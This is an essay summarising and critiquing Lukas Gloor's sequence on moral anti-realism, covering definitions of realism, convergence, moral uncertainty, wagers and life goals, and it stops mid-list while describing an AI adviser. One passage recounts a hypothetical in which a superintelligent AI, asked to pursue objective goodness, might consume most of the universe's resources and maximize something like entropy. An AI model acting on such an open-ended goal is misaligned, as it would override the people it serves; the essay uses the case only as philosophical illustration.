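# Lukas Gloor's moral anti-realism sequence and its consequences for AI and longtermist priorities

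## Which kinds of moral realism Gloor argues against

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A moral realist can say that slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everybody approved of it, and that people can be mistaken about right and wrong much as a geologist can be mistaken about the age of a rock. Moral anti-realists deny this. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and whether any of them are true, rather than to normative ethics, which deals with what people should do.

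Lukas Gloor writes on ethics for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to do the most good. His nine-post sequence on moral anti-realism appeared on the movement's online forum between 2018 and 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent severe future suffering, funded the first post. The Center lists the first five posts together as Gloor's *Sequence on moral anti-realism* (2020), dated 24 June 2020, though the first appeared about two years earlier. Gloor revised all five in January 2022, wrote the other four over the next few months, and added an overview, *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022), on 2 April. He sets out the dispute in posts 1 and 2, argues against realism in posts 3 to 7, and describes in posts 8 and 9 how he reasons about morality without it.

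Philosophers use "moral realism" for a wide range of positions. Gloor argues only against those that would change how people should act if they were true. He calls these "moral realism worthy of the name" and spends much of the first post deciding which positions qualify.

### Two definitions of realism

In 1988 the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord proposed a definition of realism that fits any subject. A realist about some class of claims holds that the claims, taken literally, are true or false, and that some of them are true. This definition is semantic, since it concerns what sentences mean and whether they are true, and people who agree on very little can meet it. One realist may think that "X is wrong" simply means that X reduces net happiness, while another may think that it refers to a property of wrongness that no other vocabulary can capture. On some theories of language, almost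 anybody counts as a realist. For example, a minimalist about truth holds that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it, so anyone willing to say that murder is wrong can also call that claim true. Gloor sets purely semantic realism aside because accepting or rejecting it would change only how people talk.

He prefers Stephen Finlay's 2007 definition, which philosophers call ontological because it concerns what exists. On this definition, moral facts make moral claims true. The facts may involve entities such as reasons and obligations, relations such as justification, or properties such as goodness. Gloor adds that they must hold independently of anyone's beliefs. The definition leaves open whether they are facts about pleasure and suffering or about something more abstract.

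Gloor has this preference because he is not interested in what ordinary speakers mean by moral words, a question that has taken up much of metaethics. Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences do not state anything that could be true or false; in one version, "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval in the way that "Ouch!" expresses pain. Error theorists hold that moral sentences do make claims, but that these claims are always false. Gloor answers that convinced realists exist and intend their own claims as statements of fact, so those claims deserve to be assessed whatever other people mean. He compares the situation to a discussion of theology in which the philosophers keep interpreting the Bible when he wants to know whether God exists.

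A reader of the first post pointed Gloor to the philosopher Don Loeb, who argues that ordinary moral talk may be about several incompatible things at once. If so, that already seems to count against moral realism, and a philosopher who proves realism about a more coherent notion may not have proved *moral* realism. Gloor conceded that these were good points. They do little damage to his own project, though, because he mainly wants to know which claims would matter if true, and cares less about whether to call them moral realism.

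### Natural and non-natural facts

Positions also differ in how far they tie moral facts to what people want. Under subjectivism, whether a moral claim is true depends on the speaker's own desires or goals. Under intersubjectivism, it depends on the desires of several people together, as in the view that morality consists of the rules rational agents would agree on. Objectivism holds that morality is the same for everyone, regardless of what any one person wants. Gloor finds much to like in subjectivist and intersubjectivist views, but he classifies subjectivism as anti-realism and calls only objectivists realists.

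Objectivists disagree about what moral facts are. Moral naturalists identify them with natural facts, such as facts about pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. Moral non-naturalists think that non-moral language can't fully express what moral terms mean, so at best we could discover which natural facts the moral facts accompany.

The standard objection to naturalism comes from G. E. Moore, who published it in 1903. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be as confused as asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. But the question about pleasure makes sense, and Moore thought the same would be true of any natural property a philosopher might propose. Sayre-McCord gives the usual reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026). A competent speaker can also wonder whether water is H2O, even though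 it is, because two terms can refer to the same thing without their definitions showing it. He concludes that Moore's argument is "at least, not decisive", but notes that critics doubt whether "good" refers to a natural property in the way that "water" refers to a chemical.

Non-naturalists avoid Moore's open-question argument but face J. L. Mackie's objection that the moral facts they describe would be "queer", or unlike anything else people have reason to believe in. Such facts might cause nothing, people might have no way of discovering them, and their supposed influence on human motivation would need explaining. Gloor sees a trade-off between staying close to how morality seems from the inside, as non-naturalists do, and fitting it easily into the rest of what people know, which naturalists manage by adopting a weaker conception of morality.

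### Railton's naturalism

Peter Railton's 1986 paper, also called "Moral Realism", is Gloor's main example of the watering down. Railton first defines what is good for a person, in a nonmoral sense, as what that person would desire with full information about the relevant facts. On this account, a drug is not good for a patient who wants it only because she has not heard about its side effects. Railton then takes morality to concern what would be good in this sense from an impartial point of view, with equal concern for everyone affected.

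Railton's account of a person's good is close to subjectivism. Impartiality makes the result objectivist, because facts about which arrangements would best satisfy everybody's informed desires do not depend on who is asking. But Railton offers only an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, and attaches no obligations to these facts. He writes that "rationality does go relative when it goes instrumental, but epistemology need not follow". On this view, someone who understands what would be good for everyone and does not care has made no mistake of reasoning.

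Gloor would call an axiology without obligations moral realism if there were exactly one correct axiology, but he thinks Railton's account leaves too much open for that. Nobody has specified "what a person would desire with full information" in a way that matches all the intuitions about when satisfying a desire is worth anything. The "impartial point of view" could mean several things. The account also does not extend easily to population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. For example, to choose between a small population with excellent lives and a far larger one with merely decent lives by asking what is good for everyone, one must first decide whether "everyone" includes people who might never exist.

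Railton presents this openness as a strength because a utilitarian, a Kantian and even a non-cognitivist could accept his equation of moral rightness with rationality from a social point of view. Gloor thinks it suggests that the question of which reading is correct may have no answer. He still credits Railton with showing that at least one view of the good is defensible and that some others are plainly false, which is enough to refute a sceptic who denies that anyone can reason objectively about morality. But this gives very little guidance to people who already want to help others and disagree about how.

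One reader objected that not yet knowing an answer is poor evidence that there is none. There is a correct percentage of Americans who are allergic to bees, even if nobody in a conversation knows it. Gloor replied that a realist who does not advance a particular moral theory has trouble explaining how he could know that a single correct one exists. The reply has some force because everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as the allergy rate, whereas the competing readings of "impartial" differ on what to measure. This difference does not show that no reading will ever prevail, and Gloor does not say that it does.

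### The two versions "worthy of the name"

Two positions meet Gloor's criteria. The first is irreducible normativity, the idea that some facts about what one ought to do cannot be expressed in non-normative terms and bind people whatever their goals. This idea is the core of non-naturalism, and it would also cover reasons outside morality in the narrow sense, such as a person's reasons to look after himself. Derek Parfit, its best-known recent defender, held that one can convey the concept only through examples, such as the thought that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony. Gloor doubts that such facts exist, that anyone could know them if they did, and that the concept means anything.

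The other position, which Gloor calls One Compelling Axiology, is similar to Railton's but more ambitious. It would combine a complete theory of what is good or bad for an individual with one of what it means to do good for others impartially. It would have to specify which beings matter and how much, whether creating new beings counts in itself, and how to add up value in an infinite universe. For each question, it would also need compelling arguments for one answer over the other plausible ones. Gloor doesn't restrict what the theory could identify as good, which might be pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of goods such as friendship and love, or something nobody has thought of.

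Gloor proposes a convergence test for this kind of realism. The test supposes that all philosophers and philosophically inclined people reflect under ideal conditions, with every aid they could coherently ask for. Naturalist realism in his strong sense is true if they would all find the question precise enough to answer and come to largely the same conclusions. Their agreement must be nearly unanimous and concern a highly specific view. Gloor admits that the criterion is loose and that nobody can run the test with present technology, and he does not offer it as a definition of the word "moral". Convergence interests him because it would matter to a person who cares about helping others. If everyone reached the same views regardless of their initial quirks, that person would have little reason to trust his present opinions over those of someone he now finds badly wrong.

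In an endnote to *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (2022), the sixth post, Gloor discusses three objections to the test and calls them forceful.

- "Ideal conditions" is itself vague, and small changes to the set-up might change the outcome. Gloor answers that one can imagine convergence robust enough to survive such changes, and that his realism is meant to hold at least in that case.
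- The reasoners might agree only because they happen to share the same subjective values. Gloor thinks that a common destination would matter to people even so.
- What seems self-evident shifts over the centuries, so reasoners born in the seventeenth century might have converged on something else. He replies that he counts only impartial thinking as moral thinking, and that earlier people who did not take an impartial stance were answering another question.

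The last reply has a drawback, because the more views Gloor rules out in advance as not really about morality, the more easily those who remain can agree, and the less anyone could learn from their agreement about morality in the ordinary sense.

Some realists reject the test because they think even the best reasoners could miss the moral truth. Gloor says he does not understand what would make a claim true if everyone could be wrong about it under ideal conditions. Non-naturalists will not accept that answer, which is one reason irreducible normativity needs separate treatment.

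Other readers thought Gloor had set too demanding a standard. One asked why universal agreement on a simple principle such as "reduce unnecessary suffering" should not be enough, given how many people would have to change their lives to comply with it. Gloor partly agreed, writing that his criteria were perhaps "a bit too strict" and that he would be extremely surprised even by an axiology that settled population ethics but left a few other things open. But he still holds that agreement on easy cases is not enough. He uses the term "minimalist moral realism" for the view that a few self-evident claims are true, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong. He accepts this view but denies that it helps with the questions on which effective altruists disagree.

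This classification is Gloor's own, and many philosophers classify these views differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sayre-McCord says realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some are true. Some accounts add that the facts must be independent of human thought and practice, but he treats that as optional, and he lists Railton among the realists without reservation. He also reports a disagreement over constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on what people would endorse from some specified standpoint. Many realists think this changes the subject, while others consider it a serious candidate for a defence of realism. In *Debate*, posted on the forum where Gloor published, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defined realism as the idea that "there are some stance independent moral truths", meaning truths that do not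 depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Under that definition, a single such truth is enough. Gloor has said that he is a realist himself if "moral realism" may cover views on which many moral questions have no answer. He disputes the claim that the hard questions have one correct answer each.

### Where realists and anti-realists part

In the second post, Gloor asks what moral realists and anti-realists disagree about. He begins by saying that people who give up moral realism usually go on arguing about ethics, whereas people who stop believing in God mostly stop trying to work out what God is like. Former realists still think that ethics has what Gloor calls "structure", but they interpret it differently.

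Gloor compares much moral disagreement to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Once a viewer has settled on the duck, some statements about it are true and others false. It would be a mistake, for example, to say that its beak is fully closed. But asking which animal the drawing really shows is pointless, because neither reading adds anything to the black and white marks on the page. As an animal advocate, Gloor noticed that arguments that moved some people seemed irrelevant to others. He had always taken ethics to be about making the world better for every being that matters, which implies an obligation not to buy meat from factory farms. Others took ethics to be about rules that people could agree on in order to live together, which may leave animals out. For a long time he believed that one side had to be missing what morality is about, but he now thinks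 the two sides may have been answering different questions.

The general claim is that people must choose standards of evaluation before they can assess a claim as true or false. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests exposing these standards by restating a dispute without the contested word. If two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near drop the word "sound", they will find that one meant vibrations in the air and the other meant hearing. Many realists will refuse to do the same with "ought", because they believe that any restatement loses what is in dispute. Chalmers calls such terms bedrock concepts. Gloor traces most of the disagreement to them, because realists cannot imagine doing philosophy without such concepts and anti-realists suspect that a word nobody can explain in other terms has no settled meaning.

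The drawing illustrates this position but cannot establish it, because realists dispute that rival moral theories fit the moral facts equally well, whereas everyone can see that both animals fit the same lines. Gloor also calls the comparison strained when he extends it to consciousness and personal identity.

Gloor sums up his view in the slogan "Morality is 'real' but under-defined". He calls a question under-defined when it has more than one defensible answer. Many other answers may still be wrong, just as the duck-rabbit drawing can be seen as a duck or a rabbit but not as a horse. Which defensible answer a person reaches depends on their standards, what interests them about the subject and which parts of it they choose to emphasize. Two careful people may therefore disagree about the value of creating new lives without either being mistaken, but anyone who says that torturing children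 is fine is wrong.

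## Why Gloor rejects strong realism without accepting nihilism

If Gloor is right that morality is under-defined, both versions of realism he thinks deserve the name must be false. He argues against irreducible normativity in the third post and against convergence mainly in the eighth. He argues in the sixth that people who are unsure what morality requires cannot be confident that strong realism is true.

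### Against irreducible normativity

Gloor begins with evolution. People find babies cute and honey sweet because ancestors who reacted in these ways left more descendants, and nobody concludes that honey is sweet in itself. He thinks moral intuitions and the sense that morality is objective have a similar history. The philosopher Michael Ruse regards that sense of objectivity as an illusion that makes people better cooperators.

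In 2006 Sharon Street argued that the evolution of moral intuitions poses a dilemma for realists. If evolution shaped the intuitions without regard to the normative facts, only luck could have made them accurate. If the intuitions do track the facts, realists must explain why selection for survival and reproduction had that result. A realist might answer that grasping the facts helped people survive. Gloor replies that if the facts affected the brain in this way, scientists could presumably describe them in physical terms, so they would not be irreducible. The dilemma is not a problem for naturalists, since it is easy to see why evolution produced creatures that value pleasure.

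Gloor calls such arguments forceful but not decisive, and a commenter on the post gave two reasons for caution. First, in surveys, most people without philosophical training treat some moral questions, such as murder, as objective and others, such as abortion, as relative, so there may be no general intuition of objectivity for evolution to explain. Second, the commenter cited William FitzPatrick, who argues that evolution need only have given people general powers of reasoning, which they can then apply to particular subjects. His point works well for physics, where experiments expose mistakes, but realists would have to explain what exposes mistakes in ethics.

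In his argument about meaning, Gloor goes further and doubts that realists have a concept they could be right or wrong about. He invents "super-reasons". If there is a super-reason to do something, people ought to do it whatever anyone wants. By stipulation, people know nothing else about super-reasons, so for all anyone could tell, there is one to clap three times every Friday. Gloor sees no point in caring about them. The word "ought" matters to people because they have learned to attach it to things they care about, such as kindness and accurate beliefs, and super-reasons are defined without reference to any of those things.

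Parfit would reject the comparison because realists illustrate their concept with claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as his claim that we have reason to avoid agony. But Gloor accepts those claims too, because they appeal to nearly everyone. To disagree with him about anything practical, a realist needs irreducible reasons that apply to disputed questions, and has to explain what determines which side those reasons support.

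Gloor thinks examples alone can't give a word a precise meaning, because people extend a word from the same kind of examples in different ways. A child who has only played games with a single winner and a child used to cooperative games may disagree about whether some new activity is a game, and no further fact settles who is right. The formula "H2O" is more precise because anyone who knows a little chemistry can use it to work out that ice and steam qualify and dry ice doesn't. Moral philosophers have no shared background theory that would let them apply moral terms in the same way.

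Gloor concludes that realists must describe a single set of principles that stands out from all the others. But then the case for irreducible normativity succeeds or fails together with the case for naturalism. He suspects that Parfit held a view of this kind, since Parfit thought that utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists were climbing the same mountain from different sides.

The weakest step here is Gloor's claim that a word refers to nothing if its users don't know how it refers. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its composition. They could do so because they drank it and washed in it. Non-naturalists do not usually claim that normative facts affect anybody in that way, so they need another account of how normative words refer to those facts.

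### Reasons for belief

Realists can reply that these doubts undermine reasons for belief as well as moral reasons. If there are no irreducible reasons, there are none to believe anything, including evolutionary biology and anti-realism itself. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau use this parallel to argue that anyone who is a realist about one kind of reason should also be a realist about moral reasons.

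Gloor accepts the parallel and gives up irreducible reasons for belief as well. He still prefers beliefs that follow from premises he accepts, fit with his other beliefs, and rest on observation or trustworthy sources. He considers anti-realism well supported by those standards, and he thinks anyone who demands a further kind of justification assumes the point in dispute. This answers the charge that anti-realism refutes itself. But without irreducible reasons for belief, he cannot say that someone with quite different standards of evidence is mistaken by any standard independent of people's own, which is harder to accept about fossils than about ethics. He adds that the parallel does not support realism in the sense of convergence, because experts could agree about how to weigh evidence and still disagree about morality.

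Parfit also charged that subjectivists leave reasons without a foundation, because they trace a person's reasons to desires and can give no reason for the desires themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future suffering on every day except Tuesdays. If the man is well informed and consistent, a subjectivist has no argument that he ought to care about suffering on Tuesdays. The supposed consequence, as summarized in a New York Review of Books review of Parfit's *On What Matters*, is that without objective reasons or values, there are no truths about morality.

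Gloor agrees that justification has to stop somewhere. He treats basic principles as axioms and thinks the only justification anyone can have for them is finding them self-evident. Parfit's examples also end in claims that Parfit can only call self-evident. The two therefore differ mainly over whether anything outside the person who holds these claims makes them true.

### Against convergence

Strong naturalist realism, as Gloor defines it, requires that nearly all ideal reasoners would reach the same specific account of doing good. In the eighth post, *The Life-Goals Framework* (2022), he explains why he doesn't expect this. He starts with what is good for a single person. Some people would reorganize their lives to raise their chance of surviving for a billion years, while others would rather enjoy the coming decades and accept death. Some would enter a machine that gave them wonderful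 but illusory experiences, and others would refuse. Gloor thinks people settle these questions much as they choose careers, by picturing different futures and choosing the one they are most satisfied to commit to. The choice depends on temperament and circumstances, and there is no objectively correct career. On views like Railton's, doing good impartially means promoting what is good for each individual, so the lack of a single answer about individual good carries over to altruism.

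A realist could reply that people may value different lives as long as everyone gets what they prefer. Gloor thinks highly of this theory, preference utilitarianism, but thinks it is not specific enough. Human motives conflict, so someone has to decide which of them count as preferences and how to weigh a lifelong aim against a passing desire. What counts as a preference is even less clear for animals, which make no long-term plans. The theory also leaves open how to treat people who might never exist.

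Satisfying people's preferences can also fail to benefit them. Gloor compares a narcissist who dreams of being emperor of his own planet with an activist who wants animals to suffer less. A preference utilitarian would, at least initially, care equally about both goals, although achieving the activist's goal might do nothing for her well-being. Gloor therefore reads preference utilitarianism mainly as a proposal for how people with different goals should cooperate, while granting that one could also defend it as a form of altruism.

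Gloor argues in the seventh post against the view that pleasure is the missing moral fact. He adds in the eighth that a consistent hedonist has to resist short-term pleasures to plan for greater ones, which shows that she can care about something other than her pleasure. She could use this ability to maximize pleasure or for another purpose, so he does not expect every careful reasoner to become a hedonist.

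These arguments show that thoughtful people now give different answers and that no known argument compels them to agree. They are weaker evidence about whether people would agree under ideal conditions. A reader with realist sympathies observed that people agree more on old questions than on new ones, such as population ethics, as one would expect if they were halfway to convergence. Gloor answered that one would expect the same pattern if the newer questions had no single answer. That seems right, so his case rests on the lack of any positive reason to expect agreement.

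### Moral uncertainty and confident realism

Many people are sure that moral questions have right answers but unsure what the answers are. In the sixth post, Gloor argues that this combination is unstable. His argument has five steps:

1. Strong realists believe in a moral reality that is independent of what anyone thinks and settles the disputed questions.
2. To be morally uncertain, in the realist's sense, is to have only an unclear grasp of that reality.
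3. Confidence in such a reality requires evidence that it extends to the disputed questions, and self-evident claims about easy cases provide none.
4. Only a view of the moral reality clear enough to show why careful reasoners would converge on it could provide that evidence.
5. Morally uncertain people lack such a view, so they can't justifiably be confident that strong realism is true.

So morally uncertain people should either also be uncertain about realism or be confident anti-realists. Gloor allows an exception, which he calls trivial, for someone who accepts realism because a trusted expert says it is true.

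He considers three ways out. A realist might claim to know some moral facts, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, and add that others could be forever unknowable. Gloor finds the addition pointless, since nobody could act on such facts, and unintelligible. He argues that anyone who calls an unknown fact "moral" must have some idea of what would make it true, which makes it knowable at least in theory. This does not follow if "knowable" means that people can actually find out. Nobody will ever learn how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, even though that is a familiar kind of fact. Gloor could answer that somebody might have counted them.

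A more cautious realist might be certain only of minimalist realism, which Gloor accepts, and leave open whether there are further moral truths. This realist would then be uncertain whether strong realism is true, which is what Gloor set out to show.

A realist could still reply that people see moral reality dimly but well enough to know that it exists. Someone who glimpses a big grey animal behind the bushes knows it is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Perhaps the first chemists and mathematicians were in the same position. Gloor disagrees. A cave-dweller's idea of "counting and things related to it" did not settle whether geometry or imaginary numbers were included. Chemists and mathematicians made their subjects precise using methods they came to share, and moral philosophers have no such methods.

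The commenter Shakked Noy disputed the contrast, arguing that mathematicians, like moral philosophers, postulate axioms, derive theorems and revise each in light of the other, and that mathematical axioms may be no less controversial than moral ones. Noy has a point about method, but it does little to support realism. Mathematicians who disagree about an axiom can explore what follows from accepting or rejecting it without insisting that one system is the true one. Treating moral disagreements the same way would be close to Gloor's own position.

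Another commenter, finm, objected that moral uncertainty doesn't require realism, because a person can include error theory among the views they are uncertain about. Gloor answered that he had never claimed otherwise. He is arguing against confident realism, and he wants morally uncertain people to notice that they may also be unsure whether a single answer exists, since this could change how they deal with their uncertainty.

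The argument depends on Gloor's narrow definition of realism. If realism requires only one moral truth that is independent of anyone's attitudes, a person can be a confident realist because they are sure torture is wrong, yet remain unsure about nearly everything else. Not all ambitious realists expect a precise answer to every question, either. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, stressed that he had allowed for indeterminacy and for options that are only imprecisely equal in value. Such a realist is closer to Gloor than the definition suggests.

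Even under the narrow definition, step 4 is too strong, because we can have evidence that an answer exists before we know what it is. A mathematician can prove that chess has a definite result under perfect play without knowing the result. Gloor could object that the rules of chess fix what counts as a result, while philosophers have agreed on no such rules for ethics. But his own convergence test makes strong realism a prediction about what reasoners would conclude. Suppose a thousand philosophers reflected separately under ideal conditions, and a reliable clerk reported that their sealed answers all matched. Anyone who heard the report would have good grounds for strong realism without knowing the answer.

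The tension therefore comes from present evidence rather than logic. Nobody has received such a report, and even utilitarians, whose reasoning Gloor considers the closest to science, still disagree about what well-being is. In 1984 Parfit wrote only that "it is not irrational to have high hopes" of agreement in ethics. Gloor suspects from this wording that Parfit also thought moral uncertainty was incompatible with confident realism.

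### Whether anything matters without realism

Some people conclude that if strong realism is false, nothing matters. Gloor calls this view nihilism and denies that it follows. Parfit discusses an older version of this dispute in *Normativity*. R. M. Hare imagined an objector who complained that Hare had shown only that people are concerned about things, and that values are overthrown if such feelings are all there is. Hare thought there was nothing for him to deny, because no other view made sense. Parfit replied that on Hare's account, people who call something important express their concern without claiming that it really matters.

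Gloor agrees with Hare. Since he can't make sense of irreducible normativity, he doesn't see what people lose by giving it up. His example is Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would save a child drowning nearby should also help distant children by donating. Singer wrote of obligations, but Gloor thinks people respond to the argument because they care about children and want to be the sort of person who helps. Someone who stops believing in external obligations can still see the price of a luxury watch and think of what the money could do for people in extreme poverty. Gloor expects little loss of moral motivation if philosophers explain anti-realism thoughtfully, though he offers no data.

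Gloor admits the frustrating consequence that some people will make outrageous choices without committing any error of reasoning. A commenter thought he conceded too much, since an anti-realist can still say that these people are *morally* wrong and refuse to tolerate what they do. Gloor's view allows that judgment, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants the wrongdoer to be irrational as well.

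### The wager on irreducible normativity

Some people accept that realism is probably false but act as though it were true, because they think more is at stake if it is. Gloor discusses the version of this wager based on irreducible normativity in his fourth post, *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails* (2020). He builds it from an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who holds that if some fact would give a person a reason to act, then even a small chance of that fact gives them some reason. Suppose a woman has self-interested reasons to buy a watch but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that moral reasons exist and favour giving the money to charity. By Huemer's principle she has a reason to donate, though it may be very weak. The wager becomes powerful only if we add the premise that irreducible reasons, if they exist, matter infinitely more than anything else, because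 then any credence in them above zero is enough to decide what she should do.

Gloor raises two difficulties that he does not consider decisive. The first is that someone who thinks the concept is as confused as that of a square circle has little basis for guessing what such reasons would favour. Modesty might still call for some credence, because 56.4 percent of the philosophers in a survey published in 2014 accepted or leaned toward moral realism, though that figure includes naturalists. The second difficulty, which comes from William MacAskill, is that anti-realists assign actions no objective value at all, rather than a value of zero. Any credence in their view therefore puts an undefined term into the expected value calculation and makes the result undefined. A commenter suggested avoiding the calculation by choosing whatever some theories favour and none oppose, but then noted that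 this rule almost never applies, because one would need exactly zero credence in every theory that favours the opposite, including a theory on which involuntary suffering is good.

Gloor mainly objects that the wager begs the question, because its infinite weight comes from the realist's own view of what matters. By an anti-realist's standards, failing at what one cares about "can be as catastrophic as it gets", and there is no neutral scale for comparing the stakes under the two views. Without such a scale, Gloor cannot show that the stakes are equal either, only that nobody has to accept that they are infinitely unequal. He does not contest a milder wager, on which actions matter only somewhat more if irreducible normativity is true.

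The commenter MichaelA considered anti-realism far more likely than realism, but had a strong intuition that arbitrary reasons would matter far less than objective ones, perhaps infinitely less. Gloor agreed that the wager on realism works for someone whose values give that intuition near-total weight. He calls this stance "metaethical fanaticism" and reports that two effective altruists told him they held it.

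The fifth post is a dialogue meant to put people off wagering on moral realism. Bob has built a superintelligent AI and asks it to do whatever is objectively good in the irreducible sense. The AI puts the chance that this request is meaningful, in a way that a better-informed Bob would care about, at 0.2 percent. It warns him that it would have to spend most of the universe's resources working out what he might mean, and could end up maximizing something like entropy. Bob wants to stipulate that goodness involves the well-being of sentient creatures, but realizes that he would then be relying on his own moral intuitions. The story is effective against unlimited wagers. But as a commenter pointed out, a person could refuse to act on probabilities below, say, 0.01 percent, and so stop wagering if the evidence against realism became strong enough.

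### The wager on naturalist realism

If ideal reflection would lead everyone to the same moral view, people should avoid committing to one too early. In the ninth post, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), Gloor asks when the possibility of such agreement is a reason to hold off on forming convictions. He defines convictions as opinions about values that a person is confident of keeping and guards against unwanted change.

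Gloor uses pictures in which each mountain represents a complete and coherent moral view. If fog hides the landscape, the viewer should be uncertain about realism. If a single mountain is clearly visible, realism is true. If several are, it makes no sense to ask which is correct. A person who sees several may already have picked one, may want to pick one but find every choice arbitrary, or may have no interest in any of them. He adds that some fog always remains, and that what look like separate hills could be the outskirts of one huge mountain.

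The wager works for people who find every choice arbitrary, since they lose nothing by reflecting further. But people who have already settled on a moral view would have to give up a conviction to follow it. Gloor compares them to a runner who trains for marathons while knowing that others judge fitness by the 100 metres. He claims that losing such a conviction would be as bad as missing the true morality.

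Gloor argues that moral convictions have the same content whether or not naturalist realism is true. They are about the ways of doing good that a person finds appealing enough to be worth organizing a life around. Naturalist realism is true if all careful reasoners would find the same things appealing, and false otherwise. Either way, the person cares about something concrete, such as helping people, and not about the label "moral".

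An example with invented numbers shows why this claim matters. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 in realism, and her present conviction has a 0.2 chance of being correct if realism is true. Reflection leads her to the true morality if there is one, and otherwise leaves her conviction unchanged half the time. She scores 1 if she acts on the true morality or, if there is none, on her present conviction. Otherwise she scores 0.

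| | Keep the conviction | Defer to reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes under both views | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Nothing at stake under anti-realism | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |

If the stakes are equal under realism and anti-realism, she should keep her conviction unless her credence in realism rises above about 0.38. If nothing is at stake under anti-realism, she should defer. But Gloor doesn't need the stakes to be exactly equal. At a credence of 0.1, she should keep her conviction as long as outcomes under anti-realism matter more than about 18 percent as much as outcomes under realism.

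Some people will still feel that a conviction is worth much less if other careful reasoners would reject it. Gloor imagines a critic who objects that morality isn't supposed to be arbitrary in this way, and replies that realist habits of thought have probably shaped the critic's intuitions. That may explain the feeling, but it doesn't show that the critic should give it up. By Gloor's standards, someone who on reflection cares about agreement for its own sake isn't making a mistake, and for her the stakes really are unequal.

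The example also counts any change of conviction under anti-realism as a total loss. If the person would be equally content to act on whatever conclusion she reached by reflecting, deferring would score 1 under both views and beat keeping her conviction even if the stakes were equal. Her choice therefore depends on how much authority she gives to the person she would become by reflecting.

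## Moral reflection and deferring to an AI adviser

Gloor's account of how much authority to give one's future self does not appeal to moral facts. It starts with what he calls life goals, which he thinks people can have instead.

### Life goals and life plans

*The Life-Goals Framework* defines a life goal as an objective that a person values for its own sake and pursues strategically across their whole life. People with a life goal look for better ways to achieve it, including changing their own habits, and try not to drift away from it. Gloor calls most objectives life plans, which people pursue less strategically, usually to satisfy needs such as status or curiosity. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at her hospital and never ask whether she could save more by donating to fight global poverty. Saving lives is then her life plan, and it would become a life goal if she arranged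 her career and money around it.

Nobody has to have a life goal. Gloor writes that life goals give people a sense of purpose, but that they make daily life more stressful and can lead to extremism in those who feel entitled to override other people's goals.

Gloor thinks people choose life goals in the same way they might choose between skiing and staying at home on a winter weekend. In his example, he imagines the fun on the slopes and the cold queues, then the warm living room and the sense of missing out. He already knows roughly how each weekend would feel, but the decision is hard because he wants both to be comfortable and to be someone who leads an active life. He keeps redescribing the options until one seems clearly his own. If he settles on skiing, he comes to see the weekend at home as "lazy and boring" rather than "warm and cozy". People can use this ability to rationalize, but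 they also need it to keep a commitment when they are tempted to give it up. On Gloor's view, the future people commit to when they choose a life goal need not be the one in which they would be happiest.

This describes how people choose and does not tell them what to choose. Gloor accepts that because he thinks what is good for someone has to appeal to them by their own lights. But he also thinks some life goals are ill-inspired. He imagines a woman with agoraphobia who builds her life around happy moments close to her house. She may have adopted this goal to cope with her fear rather than because she really wants it. Gloor cannot say exactly what makes such an identity "unhealthily limiting". In an endnote, he names this as one place where his remaining credence in naturalist realism makes him want to think further.

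With a directly specified life goal, such as reducing animal suffering, the person already understands the objective. An indirectly specified life goal instead gives a procedure for finding the objective. Deferring to moral reflection is indirectly specified because the person aims to act on whatever they would conclude after thinking at length under ideal conditions. They adopt this goal as a means to better values, but it is also a commitment in its own right, because they have already decided to treat their better-informed self as an authority.

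One reader asked why the definition should include guarding against change, since most people with a life goal would not mind if honest conversations with someone they had fallen in love with led them to revise it. Gloor answered that a life goal can have flexible parts around a stable core, or can itself be to value reflection. The reader found this a clunky way of describing ordinary open-mindedness. It would therefore be a mistake to draw a sharp line between having convictions and deferring, and Gloor himself treats deferring as a matter of degree.

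### What people can be wrong about

People who change their minds about ethics usually think they have learned something. Gloor thinks this about his own past changes, which don't seem to him like random drift. Since he doesn't believe in moral facts, he proposes that people can instead be right or wrong about their idealized values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. For example, a woman who ignores the suffering of fish because she assumes they feel nothing, but would care about it if she knew more, is wrong about her idealized values, whether or not any moral fact makes her indifference wrong.

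The proposal appeals to people who are unsure about realism. If there is an objective morality, a perfectly wise and informed person has the best chance of finding it. If there isn't, people can still learn something that matters to them from their idealized values.

Both advantages require a definite answer to what the person would value. Gloor says idealized values might be "here for us to discover", in which case a person who reflected with an open mind would reach the same conclusions every time. Alternatively, reflection might never settle anything until the person commits to some principles and makes them part of who they are. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but that people underestimate how much of their values they have to create.

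### How a reflection procedure works

"Perfectly wise and informed" is too vague to decide between these possibilities, so *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* spells it out as the result of a reflection procedure. A procedure consists of an environment, which determines what the person can do, and a strategy for using it. Gloor's example runs roughly as follows:

1. The person moves to a comfortable place for thinking, such as a mansion by a lake, while the outside world stands still.
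2. A superintelligent AI adviser, fluent in many schools of philosophy and programmed to be value-neutral, answers questions.
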